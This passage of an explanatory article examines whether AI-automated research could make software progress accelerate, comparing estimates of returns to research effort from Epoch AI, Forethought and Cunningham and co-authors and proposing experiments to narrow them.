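*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* summarises the same research as progress of 1.5x a year at small scale and 2.5x a year at the scale of leading models. If research effort triples each year, r is 0.37 and 0.83 respectively. Epoch AI gives a slightly lower rate of 2.23x a year at 10^23 operations. The absolute rates differ, but the logarithm of the rate is again roughly twice as large at the larger scale.

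Epoch AI argues that existing models of the loop overstate the role of research effort because their equations don't treat growing training compute as a source of software progress. The equations in Forethought's 2025 model have this problem, but its value for r already includes a factor of 9/16 to adjust for it. That factor is the ratio of two estimates of the doubling time for image recognition, 9 months and, at a fixed level of performance, 16 months. Newer evidence from language models supports a similar reduction, so a forecaster who starts from an r of 1.2 should not halve it again.

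Scale dependence could also raise the estimate of future progress. Forethought describes pools of improvements that become available as training compute grows. Researchers have explored the pools available at smaller scales, but an automated workforce might start at a scale where much is still undiscovered. For example, if developers had reached 10^32 operations when that workforce started, there might be many useful algorithms that give no benefit at 10^27. Past progress at fixed compute would then be a poor guide to future progress, because it came from different pools.

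There is little direct evidence for a rich pool at larger scales. Forethought offers the human brain as an analogy, since it is largely a scaled-up primate brain but can do many calculations that other primates can't. The analogy makes the idea plausible but gives no value for r. The slower past rate at fixed compute deserves more weight because it is based on trained models, though those models were tiny.

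Better data could weaken the bottleneck too. Epoch AI notes that capabilities improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale-dependent algorithms do. Automated researchers might keep making progress by building better tasks for reinforcement learning. Ho still thinks an accelerating software loop is less likely than he did before. He estimates about a 15% chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress in one year.

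### When AI does only part of the research

The threshold of r = 1 assumes that AI has taken over all the research and that doubling software doubles the useful research effort. Today's systems still work alongside people, so a better model raises research effort by less. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* replaces the threshold with a product of three terms:

r × (effect of capabilities on research effort) × (effect of efficiency on capabilities) > 1

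Each effect is an elasticity, or the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another. Cunningham and his co-authors set r to 1 because they estimate that efficiency and research effort have both grown about 3x a year. They measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and use 6.5 for the third term. Acceleration then requires the middle term to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index must make AI research at least 15% more productive.

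They estimate the actual increase at about 9% since coding agents arrived, based on reports of how much AI speeds up engineers' work. The product is therefore roughly 0.6, too low for progress to keep accelerating without growth in other inputs. They think the figure has been rising and don't rule out acceleration in the near future.

The earlier example shows how much overlap could matter. If pretraining and post-training gains of 3x a year multiplied to 9x, r would be 2 and the product would be about 1.17, above the threshold. With the 0.6 exponent, the total gain would be 5.8x, r would be 1.6 and the product would be 0.94, below the threshold. This calculation keeps the other two terms fixed and uses the same invented gains, so it tests sensitivity to overlap and is not a forecast. It also doesn't apply to the paper's own result, which uses a single overall rate for pretraining.

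Their measure of research effort may also be out of date. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and his co-authors left this out of the calculation because they think it was still a small part of spending. If AI labour has since become a large part of research effort, effort has grown faster than 3x a year, and r is lower unless software progress has also sped up.

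In a note about the work published by METR (2026), Cunningham and Whitfill caution that the calibration is "very loose and meant to be a first draft". They describe the effect of better models on the rate of algorithmic progress as the most uncertain relationship. They found no overwhelming evidence for any one bottleneck, so they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Experiments that would narrow the range

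Ho and Whitfill both call for better experiments, because historical data can't separate the causes of progress. Ho suggests removing improvements from models at larger compute scales, measuring software progress in post-training, and testing how much researchers achieve when compute is scarce. The large-scale removal tests would show whether the gains at fixed compute are as small as the Gundlach results suggest.

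*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* proposes giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute. This would be expensive, though companies could reduce the cost by varying the amount of AI labour instead of the number of people. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both. Comparing the three answers with the current rate would give an interaction ratio for labour and compute. Managers' guesses are weaker evidence than an experiment, but companies could collect them now.

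The same paper calls for companies to publish more about the training compute of recent models, the number of researchers they employ, and their spending on experiments and AI labour. Those figures would improve the estimates of both growth rates in the formula for r. Efficiency estimates at several scales would also show whether a gain measured while compute was growing would continue if the hardware stopped growing.
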